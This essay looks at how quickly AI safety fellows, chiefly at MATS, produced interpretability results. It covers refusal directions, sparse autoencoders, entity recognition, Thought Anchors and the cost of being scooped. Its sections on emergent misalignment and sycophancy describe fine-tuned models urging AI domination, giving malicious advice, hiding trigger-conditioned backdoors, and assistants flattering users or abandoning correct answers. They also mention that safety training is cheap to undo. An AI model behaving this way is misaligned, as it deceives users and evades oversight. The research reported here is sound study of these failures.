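He was also wrong about its use outside research. The team had discussed whether publishing was safe and decided it was, because people could already undo a model's safety training cheaply by fine-tuning. There turned out to be real demand for an easier way. Nanda still thinks models with their safety training undone would have been available anyway, and that the effect on research matters more. But he is judging his own decision, and he describes the size of these effects as a guess.

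In his view, the paper succeeded because it had a compelling application. Anyone who has used a chatbot recognises refusal, and a change in it is hard to fake. The idea that a concept can be a direction was also new to many readers, and some now wrongly believe that steering vectors originated in the paper. Turner, Rimsky and others had published the technique earlier and deserve part of the credit for the paper's reputation.

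Interest in the finding has continued after the model it started with became outdated, which suggests that the question mattered. In March 2026, authors were still linking to the post in work on whether refusal in small models depends on just one direction.

Nanda's account also suggests why no one had found the answer in the nine months after Llama 2. Most of the people best able to find it assumed they already knew it and saw little reason to write a paper checking. Arditi took up the question because the more ambitious plan had stalled and he already had the data from it, not because Nanda, as a mentor, had singled it out as important.

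## Other fellowship results and what each depended on

The refusal finding came late mainly because nobody had asked the right question, but one line of work can't show how typical that is, so this section covers five other results, published between September 2023 and June 2025. MATS names a fellow on the papers about sparse autoencoders, emergent misalignment and sycophancy, and a paper on how models recognise people and places credits the programme in a footnote. The fifth, a study of written reasoning, has a less certain connection to the programme.

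### Sparse autoencoders on Pythia

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers explain this by superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. If they are right, a sparse autoencoder might recover those directions, but in early 2023 it was unclear whether this would work on a real language model.

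The method came from outside MATS. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, had shown that a simple autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data, but the method worked poorly on real language models. On 30 April 2023, Sharkey described more promising results in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, using a tiny language model whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions.

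The later MATS project grew out of attempts to repeat this work. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the new team wrote its own and made it public. In *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the team planned, "in the lead-up to SERI MATS", to try larger models and compare the features with neurons. A couple of weeks later, the team had repeated Conjecture's results on small transformers, as *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* describes. Another post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to Pythia-70M.

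For the full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 and 410 million weights. Their training penalty summed the feature strengths instead of counting the non-zero ones. Each run used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and took less than an hour on one A40, a cheaper GPU than the A100.

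They then needed to show that the features meant something. OpenAI had published an automatic scoring method in May 2023, which the team adapted:

1. GPT-4 reads five short passages in which a feature is strongly active, with its strength marked at every token, and writes a description of the feature.
2. GPT-3.5 reads the description and predicts the feature's strength at every token of ten other passages. Five come from the most active passages and five are random.
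3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real strengths.

A score of 1 means the description predicts the feature perfectly. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 (for "actions performed by a subject or object") and 0.57 (for the number 5, along with some names and nouns). The team used GPT-3.5 for the second step because scoring requires output probabilities, which OpenAI's interface returned for GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4.

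On average, the autoencoder's features scored higher than individual numbers in the residual stream, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The autoencoders also lost information. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's approximation raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

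Automatic scores look like weaker evidence now than they did in 2023, because later research found that they fail to separate trained models from random ones. The paper's other main test is stronger evidence. The team edited Pythia-410M's activations during a task like the one with John and Mary, and had to change fewer autoencoder features than statistical components to get the same effect on the answer.

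The scoring method is a better candidate for the last missing input than Pythia or computing. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post from the Summer 2023 cohort, says that many features already looked interpretable and the project needed a way to quantify this. It calls the scoring "rather expensive" and thanks OpenAI for GPT-4 credits and EleutherAI for computing. Pythia was probably not the missing input, because GPT-2 had been public since 2019 and Anthropic's group did similar work on a tiny model that it trained itself. Computing was not scarce, because a training run was short.

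Cunningham and colleagues submitted the paper on 15 September 2023, about four months after OpenAI published the scoring method. The first scored results had come out earlier that summer. MATS deserves only part of the credit, because Hoagy Cunningham was the only MATS fellow among the five authors, the project had started before the cohort did, and co-author Sharkey had developed the original method.

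Anthropic published a very similar result on 4 October, 19 days later. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, at least 160 times as many vectors as Cunningham's team used, and found that more data made the features sharper. They also found a way to revive features that had stopped activating during training. Cunningham's team had struggled with this problem when it tried its method on neurons. In one autoencoder with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough to score.

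The two groups knew about each other. Trenton Bricken had commented on Conjecture's first report and repeated its experiment on artificial data, and the Anthropic paper cites Cunningham's. Both groups were responding to Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition, so the fellows had found a research opportunity that the best-equipped competitor was already pursuing.

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. No outside fellow could have done this, because the weights were private. Cunningham, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author.

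Researchers still use the method, long after interest in Pythia-70M faded. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites applications such as strengthening refusals, removing knowledge from a model and improving search.

### How a model recognises what it knows

When asked about people who don't exist, chat models sometimes invent facts and sometimes admit that they don't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model has an internal signal for recognising a name, and whether that signal affects which response it gives. Oscar Obeso had worked on the refusal study a few months earlier.

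The team collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 models with two billion and nine billion weights for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

It then searched Gemma Scope's ready-made autoencoders for features that separated the two groups. For a feature that detects unknown entities, the measure was:

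separation = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

The team ranked features by their lowest separation across players, films, songs and cities, so a feature that worked only for basketball players could not rank first. For example, a feature that activates on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones has a separation of 0.75 for players. If its separations for films, songs and cities are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.55, it is ranked by the 0.55. The team also excluded features that activated on more than 2% of random tokens.

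The best features came from the middle layers. One activated on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". To test whether these features affected behaviour, the team used them as steering vectors in the chat version of the smaller model and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer about a player who did not exist. Refusals fell sharply when the team used a technique from the refusal study to alter the weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction.

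Certain attention heads normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the question, where the model uses those facts to answer. The "unknown" feature worked partly by reducing those heads' attention to the entity's name.

The effects were smaller in the nine-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B, for which another group had released autoencoders. The steering was also strong, at about twice the usual length of the residual-stream vector. Steering this strong could disrupt a model in many ways, so the team ran the same test with ten random features for comparison.

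Gemma Scope's autoencoders were trained mostly on base models, which had not learned to decline questions. This limitation led to an interesting finding, because the autoencoders' features still controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused a signal already present in the base model.

Gemma Scope was the last input to become available for the experiment as designed. Google released it in August 2024, and the paper appeared that November. The fellows could not easily have trained the autoencoders themselves. Covering every layer of both Gemma models takes 68 autoencoders, which would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the earlier estimate of $29 each, plus the time to get the training right. Their versions would also have been worse.

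The team could have studied this question without autoencoders. It had already sorted the entities into known and unknown, so it could have averaged the difference in activations between the two groups, as Rimsky and Arditi had done, and steered with the result. That experiment was possible in 2023. Autoencoders let the team find separate features for "known" and "unknown", which a single average would have missed, without deciding in advance that both existed.

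No other group seems to have been close to the same result. Ferrando and colleagues cite much research on how models recall facts, but that research had concentrated on facts the model had learned.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment* on 24 February 2025. MATS names Tan as the fellow on the project. The team fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, then asked them about unrelated subjects. The models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively.

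The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team adapted it from a 2024 study led by Evan Hubinger. The flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the broad misbehaviour, which did not appear in a control experiment where the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another experiment, the team trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. These models misbehaved on other subjects only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know it would have missed the problem.

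The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, which the team could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to developers in August 2024, and Alibaba released the Qwen model that November. The result came about six months after the first date and just over three months after the second.

The last missing input was probably a reason to look for the effect, rather than either release. The effect appeared in a range of models, and people had been fine-tuning both open and closed chat models since 2023. But someone who trains a model to write bad code would normally test its code and have no reason to ask for its views on humanity. The team calls the result surprising.

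Several groups tried to explain the finding once it was public, and two had results by June 2025. One was at OpenAI, where Wang and colleagues could examine GPT-4o's internals. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects has the same effect as training on insecure code, but more strongly. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

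They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed it. They think the model learned such characters from its original training text and that fine-tuning on bad answers brings them out.

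The other group, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, found emergent misalignment in small open models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. (This is not the Turner who led the research on activation addition.) Wang and colleagues, summarizing the work, report that a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. It is unconfirmed whether this follow-up came from a fellowship, so it is better evidence about open weights than about fellows.

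Turner and Soligo's team also reduced the training to a very small change, a LoRA adapter of rank one on a single weight matrix. In the earlier formula W′ = W + BA, B is then one column b and A is one row a. For an input x, the output of the matrix becomes:

W′x = Wx + b(a · x)

The adapter always adds the same vector b, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. When the matrix writes to the residual stream, training has in effect found a steering vector. A researcher can then study one direction instead of billions of changed weights.

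Open weights therefore contributed little to the discovery but a lot to its explanation. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on the 5,000 conversations in the earlier LoRA example would take about 75 minutes on an A100 and cost $2.40. Later studies have also been cheap. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) ran every fine-tuning experiment on a single H100-class GPU.

Public materials also let other people reuse the experiment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the follow-up's eight test questions and builds on its datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) tested models fine-tuned in those three areas and measured misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases.

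Open-weight models also let outsiders check OpenAI's explanation, which they could not do on GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made ordinary models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The team then searched a million documents from a public training corpus for text connected to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nobody outside OpenAI could have traced GPT-4o's features this way, because OpenAI's study used private training data.

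Some early findings now look less solid. Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove almost all the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found similarly fast recovery but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then realign them. Narrow training still produced broad misbehaviour, but the effect was more sensitive to small details of the data than earlier papers had implied.

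### Thought Anchors

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, but most interpretability methods explain how a model produces a single token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked which sentences in this reasoning determine its conclusion.

Their main model was the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

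The obvious way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model after it and demand an answer. By this measure, calculations matter most. But a calculation may only carry out a plan from several sentences earlier, and an interrupted model hasn't had the chance to act on that plan. Bogdan's team therefore let the model finish:

1. Cut the solution just before a sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times, so that it usually writes something else in that place.
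2. Cut it just after the sentence and have the model continue another 100 times.
3. Drop the continuations from the first set whose replacement sentence means roughly the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If p is the probability of each answer without the sentence and q is its probability with the sentence, then:

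importance = sum over answers of p × log(p / q)

In one of the problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, while each of the other four 6s takes four. Counting four digits for every 6 gives 20, which is wrong. Suppose the model answers 19 half the time without a certain sentence and 90% of the time with it, and otherwise answers 20. The sentence then has an importance of 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

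By this measure, the most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt and went back to an earlier step. Those that recalled facts or carried out calculations mattered less.

The team also used two methods that examined the model's internal workings. In the first, they found that some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and that these heads also attend more to sentences involving planning, doubt or checking. In the second, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. The second method's results agreed with those from the repeated continuations in 19 of 20 solutions, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the methods measure somewhat different things. The support is still modest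 and comes from only ten problems, though the team also tried its methods on other reasoning models.

This case fits the timing explanation best. The text-only method needs readable reasoning and a model that can continue a partial solution, and the attention methods also need the model's weights. DeepSeek provided all three when it released R1 and its smaller versions in January 2025, and the paper followed in June.

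Computing was an expense here but not an obstacle. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence gives about 288,000 in total. If each averages half the length of a full solution, the model generates some 600 million tokens. At 500 tokens a second, half the speed assumed earlier for a model half the size, that takes 337 hours on an A100 and costs about $650. Software that processes more texts at once would reduce the cost considerably.

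Paul Bogdan was at Duke University and Uzay Macar at the organisation Aiphabet. Their senior co-authors were Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Nanda mentors mainly through MATS, so their paper was probably fellowship work, but MATS does not appear in the author list.

Other researchers were already close to this result. Bogdan and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to apply interpretability to written reasoning and took their sentence categories from one of them. Their own contribution was measuring each sentence's effect by replacing it. Researchers still cite the paper, for example in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), published 15 months later.

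### Sycophancy in five assistants

Earlier studies had found sycophancy mostly in artificial tests, such as those in the Anthropic dataset that Rimsky used. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked whether the assistants people used were also sycophantic in ordinary tasks, and whether human feedback caused it.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using only text. All five praised an argument, poem or solution more when the user claimed to like it. When users questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even hesitantly, reduced accuracy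 by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also went along with users who credited famous poems to the wrong poet, although the assistants could name the right one when asked.

To find out why, the team examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 properties, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each property counted:

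probability of preferring A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the property, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Each α is the property's weight, and σ turns the total into the probability that people prefer A. A total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 0.24 gives 56%. The largest effect of any single property was about that 6-point difference. The model predicted 71.3% of preferences in new pairs, nearly as many as a far larger model trained for the purpose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices, although people also rewarded truthfulness.

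The last experiment used the preference model that Anthropic had built to train Claude 2. A preference model scores answers by how much people would like them. The team generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score. The answers chosen this way were less truthful than those chosen when the team first told the preference model that the user wanted the truth. Selecting more strongly for high scores increased some forms of sycophancy but decreased others, so human feedback explains only part of the behaviour.

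Very little of this work depended on a new release. Llama 2 came out 94 days before the paper, but it was only one of the five assistants tested, and the team did not study its internals. The tests would have worked on the closed models alone. The preference data was also public, so an outside group could have done everything except the experiment with Claude 2's preference model, which required access from Anthropic, where nearly all of the authors worked. MATS lists Meg Tong as a fellow on the project, while the paper describes Tong as an independent researcher.

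That same summer, Rimsky ran experiments to change the behaviour rather than measure how common it was. Other groups had published narrower tests in 2022 and 2023. Sharma and colleagues had the advantage of combining a broad set of tests with internal access. A fellow without a connection to Anthropic could have run equally broad tests but would have lacked that access.

Open weights later became useful for this question. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 public checkpoints, from base models to finished assistants, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present at every later stage. It therefore seems to appear once a model learns to act as an assistant, before any training on human preferences.

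In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used activations to separate three kinds of sycophancy perfectly from layer 14 onward. A classifier given only the text was right 57.8% of the time. Text had been enough to show that assistants were sycophantic, but not to reliably tell these kinds apart.

### The last missing input in each case

The table measures each lag up to the paper's publication, because not every project published an earlier post. Computing doesn't appear as the last missing input for any result, although donated computing and credits helped with the sparse autoencoders.

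| Result | Last missing input | Lag | Who else was close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders on Pythia | Tools: OpenAI's automatic scoring method | About 4 months | Anthropic, 19 days later |
| Recognising known entities | Tools: Gemma Scope's ready-made autoencoders | About 3 months | No close rival known |
| Emergent misalignment | None of these: the idea of testing unrelated subjects | No clear starting point; 6 months after GPT-4o fine-tuning opened | No close rival known for the discovery |
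| Turner and Soligo's follow-up | None of these: small open models were available, and the discovery itself was missing | About 4 months after the discovery | OpenAI, in the same month |
| Thought Anchors | Weights: the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 | About 5 months | Two earlier studies of written reasoning |
| Sycophancy in five assistants | None of these: private access to Claude 2's preference model, for one experiment | No clear starting point | Rimsky, and groups with narrower tests |

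## Who answers first, and how the easy questions run out

In four of those six cases, other researchers were working on the same or a similar question. Anthropic published its sparse autoencoder result 19 days after the fellows published theirs, so if the fellows had taken three weeks longer, Anthropic would have published first.

### Why fellows can start quickly

A new fellow usually has no earlier project to finish. If an important model comes out in the first weeks of a cohort, the fellow can drop a plan that is only days old, while a researcher halfway through a two-year project would lose much more by switching. The two releases that made the most new research possible both came at convenient times for fellows. Llama 2 came out during the Summer 2023 cohort, and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, the month the Winter 2025 cohort began, according to MATS. Nanda counts Paul Bogdan,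 who led the Thought Anchors study of R1's smaller versions, among his former MATS fellows.

Nanda also teaches people to change direction quickly. He advises beginners to do practice projects of one to five days, then work in sprints of one to two weeks, switching projects after each sprint unless the current one is going very well. A twelve-week programme has room for six to twelve sprints, so a fellow can try several questions before settling on one.

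Nanda's fellows practise this before they arrive. According to MATS, his candidates for the Winter 2023–24 programme took a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, and the results influenced who got in. For the cohort that started in January 2026, he planned to take about 32 candidates for the remote stage and about eight for the full programme. In one earlier cohort, eight to ten people who had not advanced to the full programme turned their sprint projects into papers with his help.

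Fellows can also publish quickly, because forum posts don't need peer review. Rimsky's first steering results and the refusal finding both came out as forum posts.

Turning early results into a paper takes longer. In its review of the April to July 2024 extension, MATS reported that almost all the fellows had stayed on because they had only just built up momentum. After ten weeks they were far from having publishable results. By the end of the extension, about 75% had published a paper, a forum post or code. MATS also gives 57% for peer-reviewed work, but describes it in one place as a share of those who published and in another as a share of the whole cohort.

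MATS extension fellows may be the best placed to react to a new release, since they have working code, a mentor and few fixed commitments. This is an inference from how the programme works, because MATS doesn't report how quickly they do so. Extensions last 6 to 12 months and start about two weeks after the main programme. In 2024, 36 of the 50 applicants got in, and most extension fellows had to find their own funding. MATS now funds the extensions, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of applicants.

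### What slows them down

Model developers don't plan their releases around fellowships. With three evenly spaced cohorts a year, someone who wants to study a new model as a fellow waits two months on average for the next start date. Three ten-week cohorts also cover only 30 weeks of the year, although extensions fill some of the gaps.

Applicants wait even longer. Applications to Nanda's January 2026 cohort closed on 29 August 2025, and the research phase began 129 days later, on 5 January. Qwen3.5 came out on 15 February, at the end of the sixth week of the twelve-week programme. A fellow who had chosen a model in January had to decide whether to keep their working code or start again with half the time left. Staying with the older model was often sensible, but it meant that someone else would run the first experiments on the new one.

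Inexperience also slows fellows down. MATS found that extension fellows struggled more with research methods and the details of machine learning than with basic programming. Many worked things out by trial and error. They also wanted more help with storing experimental results and training models by reinforcement learning. In one case, MATS did not initially put new fellows in touch with the former fellow whose research they were extending, so they missed advice that could have saved them work.

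Choosing good research questions is the skill that matters most for timing, and it is also the slowest to learn. Nanda estimates that people can get feedback on their code within minutes or hours, but need months to find out whether they choose questions well. He therefore tells beginners to get their first questions from a mentor or extend an existing paper. A fellow without a good mentor may have the time and tools to answer a new question but fail to notice it.

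### Doctoral students and company teams

Doctoral students have more freedom than fellows in some ways. Nanda says a doctorate takes four to six years and considers it one of the few ways to spend years on a subject no company would fund. A student with a tolerant supervisor could start studying a new model the day it comes out. But students often have unfinished papers, and pressure to publish makes those papers hard to abandon.

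Many fellows are doctoral students, which complicates the comparison. Of the 33 fellows Nanda supervised in four recent cohorts, nine were doing or had just finished a doctorate in machine learning, the largest group. Seven were undergraduates and five had been software engineers. If doctoral students produce results faster during a fellowship than at their universities, the likely reasons are the mentor, the deadline and the lack of other duties, rather than any difference in ability.

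Company teams don't have to wait for a fellowship to begin, and they have more computing power and private access to their own models, but managers often set their research agendas. In the cases so far, neither fellows nor company teams have consistently published first. Fellows were first on sparse autoencoders, for example, while the two groups explained emergent misalignment at nearly the same time.

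Companies and fellowships compete, but they also work together closely. In an automated count of AI safety papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences since 2019, MATS led 48 papers and Google DeepMind led 42. But Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, partly because its researchers mentor people elsewhere. A mentor at a company can steer a fellow towards a question that the company's own team has no time for, or away from one that the team is about to answer.

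### How a window closes

The first good answer to a question makes later answers much less novel. When researchers first traced circuits in language models, finding one was a result in itself. By 2025 there were enough such papers that Nanda no longer thought finding another was sufficient, and he wanted researchers to use the circuit to learn something deeper about the model.

Several groups can also reach the same answer at about the same time, as in October 2023, when MATS fellows and other groups reported that safety training in chat models could be cheaply undone. This is easy to explain if timing matters, because everyone receives a new model on the same day and many people read the same forums. A quick result by fellows is therefore weak evidence that the fellowship gave them an advantage.

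After the first answers, the remaining questions tend to need more skill, time or computing. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he began publishing in December 2022, gives a sense of the range. He graded each problem by difficulty:

| Grade | Description | Nanda's rough time estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good for beginners | A few days to two weeks, after some training |
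| B | Approachable for beginners, but substantial | At least several weeks |
| C | Harder or less clearly defined | Possibly two to three months |
| D | Ambitious, with only a rough idea to start from | None given |

A fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks is long enough for problems up to grade C. If people solve the easier problems first, later cohorts will find a higher proportion of grade C and D problems on the list, and a larger share of the remaining problems will take too long for the programme.

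Published answers also create new easy questions, though usually less valuable ones. In 2025 Nanda suggested three of the results described earlier, on refusal, emergent misalignment and Thought Anchors, as starting points for practice projects of one to five days. He noted that repeating the refusal study on a new model is easy because the data already exists, while applying the method to a new concept is harder. A beginner can now repeat in days what originally took months, though this probably teaches the beginner more than it adds to the field's knowledge.

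A simple model shows why windows should get shorter as a field grows. Suppose that *n* groups are able to answer a question. Each thinks of it independently, after an average of *T* months, and then needs *m* months to run the experiment and publish. If a group that has not yet thought of the question is equally likely to do so in any month, then:

expected lag = m + T / n

With invented but plausible numbers, where each group would take 20 months on average to think of the question, the results are:

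| Groups able to answer | Time to do the work | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 month | 5 months |
| 5 | 1 week | 4¼ months |
| 50 | 1 month | 1.4 months |
| 50 | 1 week | About 3 weeks |

Fixed start dates matter much more in a crowded field. If a fellow has to wait *d* months to begin, the chance that no other group has thought of the question by then is e^(−nd/T). For a two-month wait, the chance is 61% with five groups and less than 1% with 50.

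Real groups don't think independently, because they read the same papers and react to the same releases. They may all overlook a question for the same reason, as seems to have happened with refusal, so an easy question can stay open for a long time even in a crowded field.

### Whether the easy questions are running out

When Nanda published his list, he described mechanistic interpretability as young and "full of low-hanging fruit". The problems covered nine areas, including small language models, image models and networks trained to do arithmetic. As far as he knew, nobody had yet worked out from the weights what even one understandable neuron in a one-layer language model was doing.

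In July 2024 he added a note that the list was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. His reason was that it did not mention sparse autoencoders, which he now considered one of the more interesting areas. The new method had made other questions more attractive, and some of the old ones lost their appeal without anyone answering them.

Six months later, researchers from more than a dozen organisations published a much broader review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). It covered problems with the methods, with applying them, and with their place in society and policy. The field had many open questions, but the review was written for the whole field rather than as a list of problems that a newcomer might finish in a fortnight, so its length does not show how many easy questions remain. Nanda, a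 co-author, advises readers not to defer to it too much, because its sections were written by opinionated researchers who often disagree.

By September 2025, Nanda was warning newcomers about fads, meaning subjects that attract many people for a year or so, make some progress and then run into their limits. He named three:

- He no longer recommended studying small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, which had been one of the nine areas on his own list. Researchers already knew that such networks are sometimes understandable, and he doubted that more detailed findings would apply to real models.
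- Finding circuits made of attention heads and layers had often led nowhere, because those parts had no clear meaning by themselves.
- Small improvements to sparse autoencoders, and papers that simply applied them to another task, were at "the tail end of a fad". He included some of his own papers in this criticism.

Only 14 months earlier, he had recommended sparse autoencoders as more interesting than the areas on his list. A fellow who followed that first piece of advice and took a year to publish would have finished just as the second appeared.

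Nanda complained mostly that further answers had stopped being useful, not that none were left to find. He had also given up on the field's most ambitious goal, a complete explanation of how a model works, which he called "basically doomed". He thinks models have some understandable large-scale structure, along with a very long tail of minor behaviours that are hard to explain. He now favours using partial understanding for practical tasks, such as detecting deception or finding a goal that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model.

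Others disagree about how far to go in this direction. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the field's 2026 workshop around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches (*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). Nanda's opinion also calls for some caution. He admits that he underestimated the refusal study, so he may misjudge other easy questions too.

Fellowships have changed their mix of subjects too. In Winter 2025, MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability projects and increased the share on evaluations, oversight and control. MATS does not attribute this to a shortage of good interpretability questions. It could be selective about mentors, because 87 had applied to supervise a combined 223 fellows and the cohort was only about 80.

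#### What the paper counts show

Interpretability has grown quickly by any measure. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) counts preprints whose descriptions match terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing":

| Year | Matching preprints |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 |
| 2022 | 81 |
| 2023 | 125 |
| 2024 | 257 |
| 2025 | 657 |

The number of papers found by keyword search rose almost tenfold in four years, though such a search misses papers that use other terms and includes more papers as a term becomes fashionable. Submissions to the field's main workshop also grew, from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026.

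The number of papers could rise because new questions keep appearing or because more people are writing ever smaller variations on old ones, so a rising total does not show that more easy questions remain. Follow-ups to a single result would be better evidence, but they are hard to count. The refusal study's citations, for example, include passing mentions as well as papers that built on it.

The counts are better evidence about competition, because they show that much of the growth in AI safety research has come from people outside the field's own institutions. In 2026, only about 16% of the safety papers accepted at two of the three large conferences had an identifiable link to a dedicated safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at all three conferences had one. The method misses some links, so the true shares may be higher. Still, a fellow who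 spots an opening today has to expect that university groups unconnected to the fellowships may spot it too.

#### The case that new models renew the supply

The best reason to expect more easy questions is that new kinds of model raise questions nobody could have asked before. Reasoning models are the clearest example. Nanda thinks they require researchers to rethink many existing methods, and Thought Anchors was among the first attempts to do so. In September 2025 he believed the field was neglecting reasoning models. Researchers can also now study models that behave differently when they recognise a test, or that lie about what they have done, whereas a few years ago researchers had to practise on toy problems.

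This argument works better for new kinds of model than for new models in general. Of the releases described earlier, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 opened new subjects to outsiders, but most of the others were mainly upgrades. The new questions also become available to everyone at once. If the number of easy questions doubles while the number of researchers grows fivefold, there are fewer for each researcher.

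The field's supply of easy questions has probably been renewed several times since 2022, while the supply per researcher has probably fallen, though this is an inference. A fellow starting now can probably still find an easy and important question, but has less time to answer it before someone else does.

### What it costs to come second

How much a short window matters depends on what happens to the people who miss it. Researchers have measured this most carefully in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public database of these shapes. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publication, and it stays hidden until its release, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure before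 either version is released, both completed the work independently, and the team whose version comes out second has been scooped.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. Scooped papers were only 2.6% less likely to be published but received 21% fewer citations. For every 100 citations to the winning paper, the losing one received about 79, so its share of the total was:

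79 / (100 + 79) = 44%

Scientists expect a much larger penalty for being scooped. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents guessed, on average, that the scooped paper would get 59% fewer citations. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

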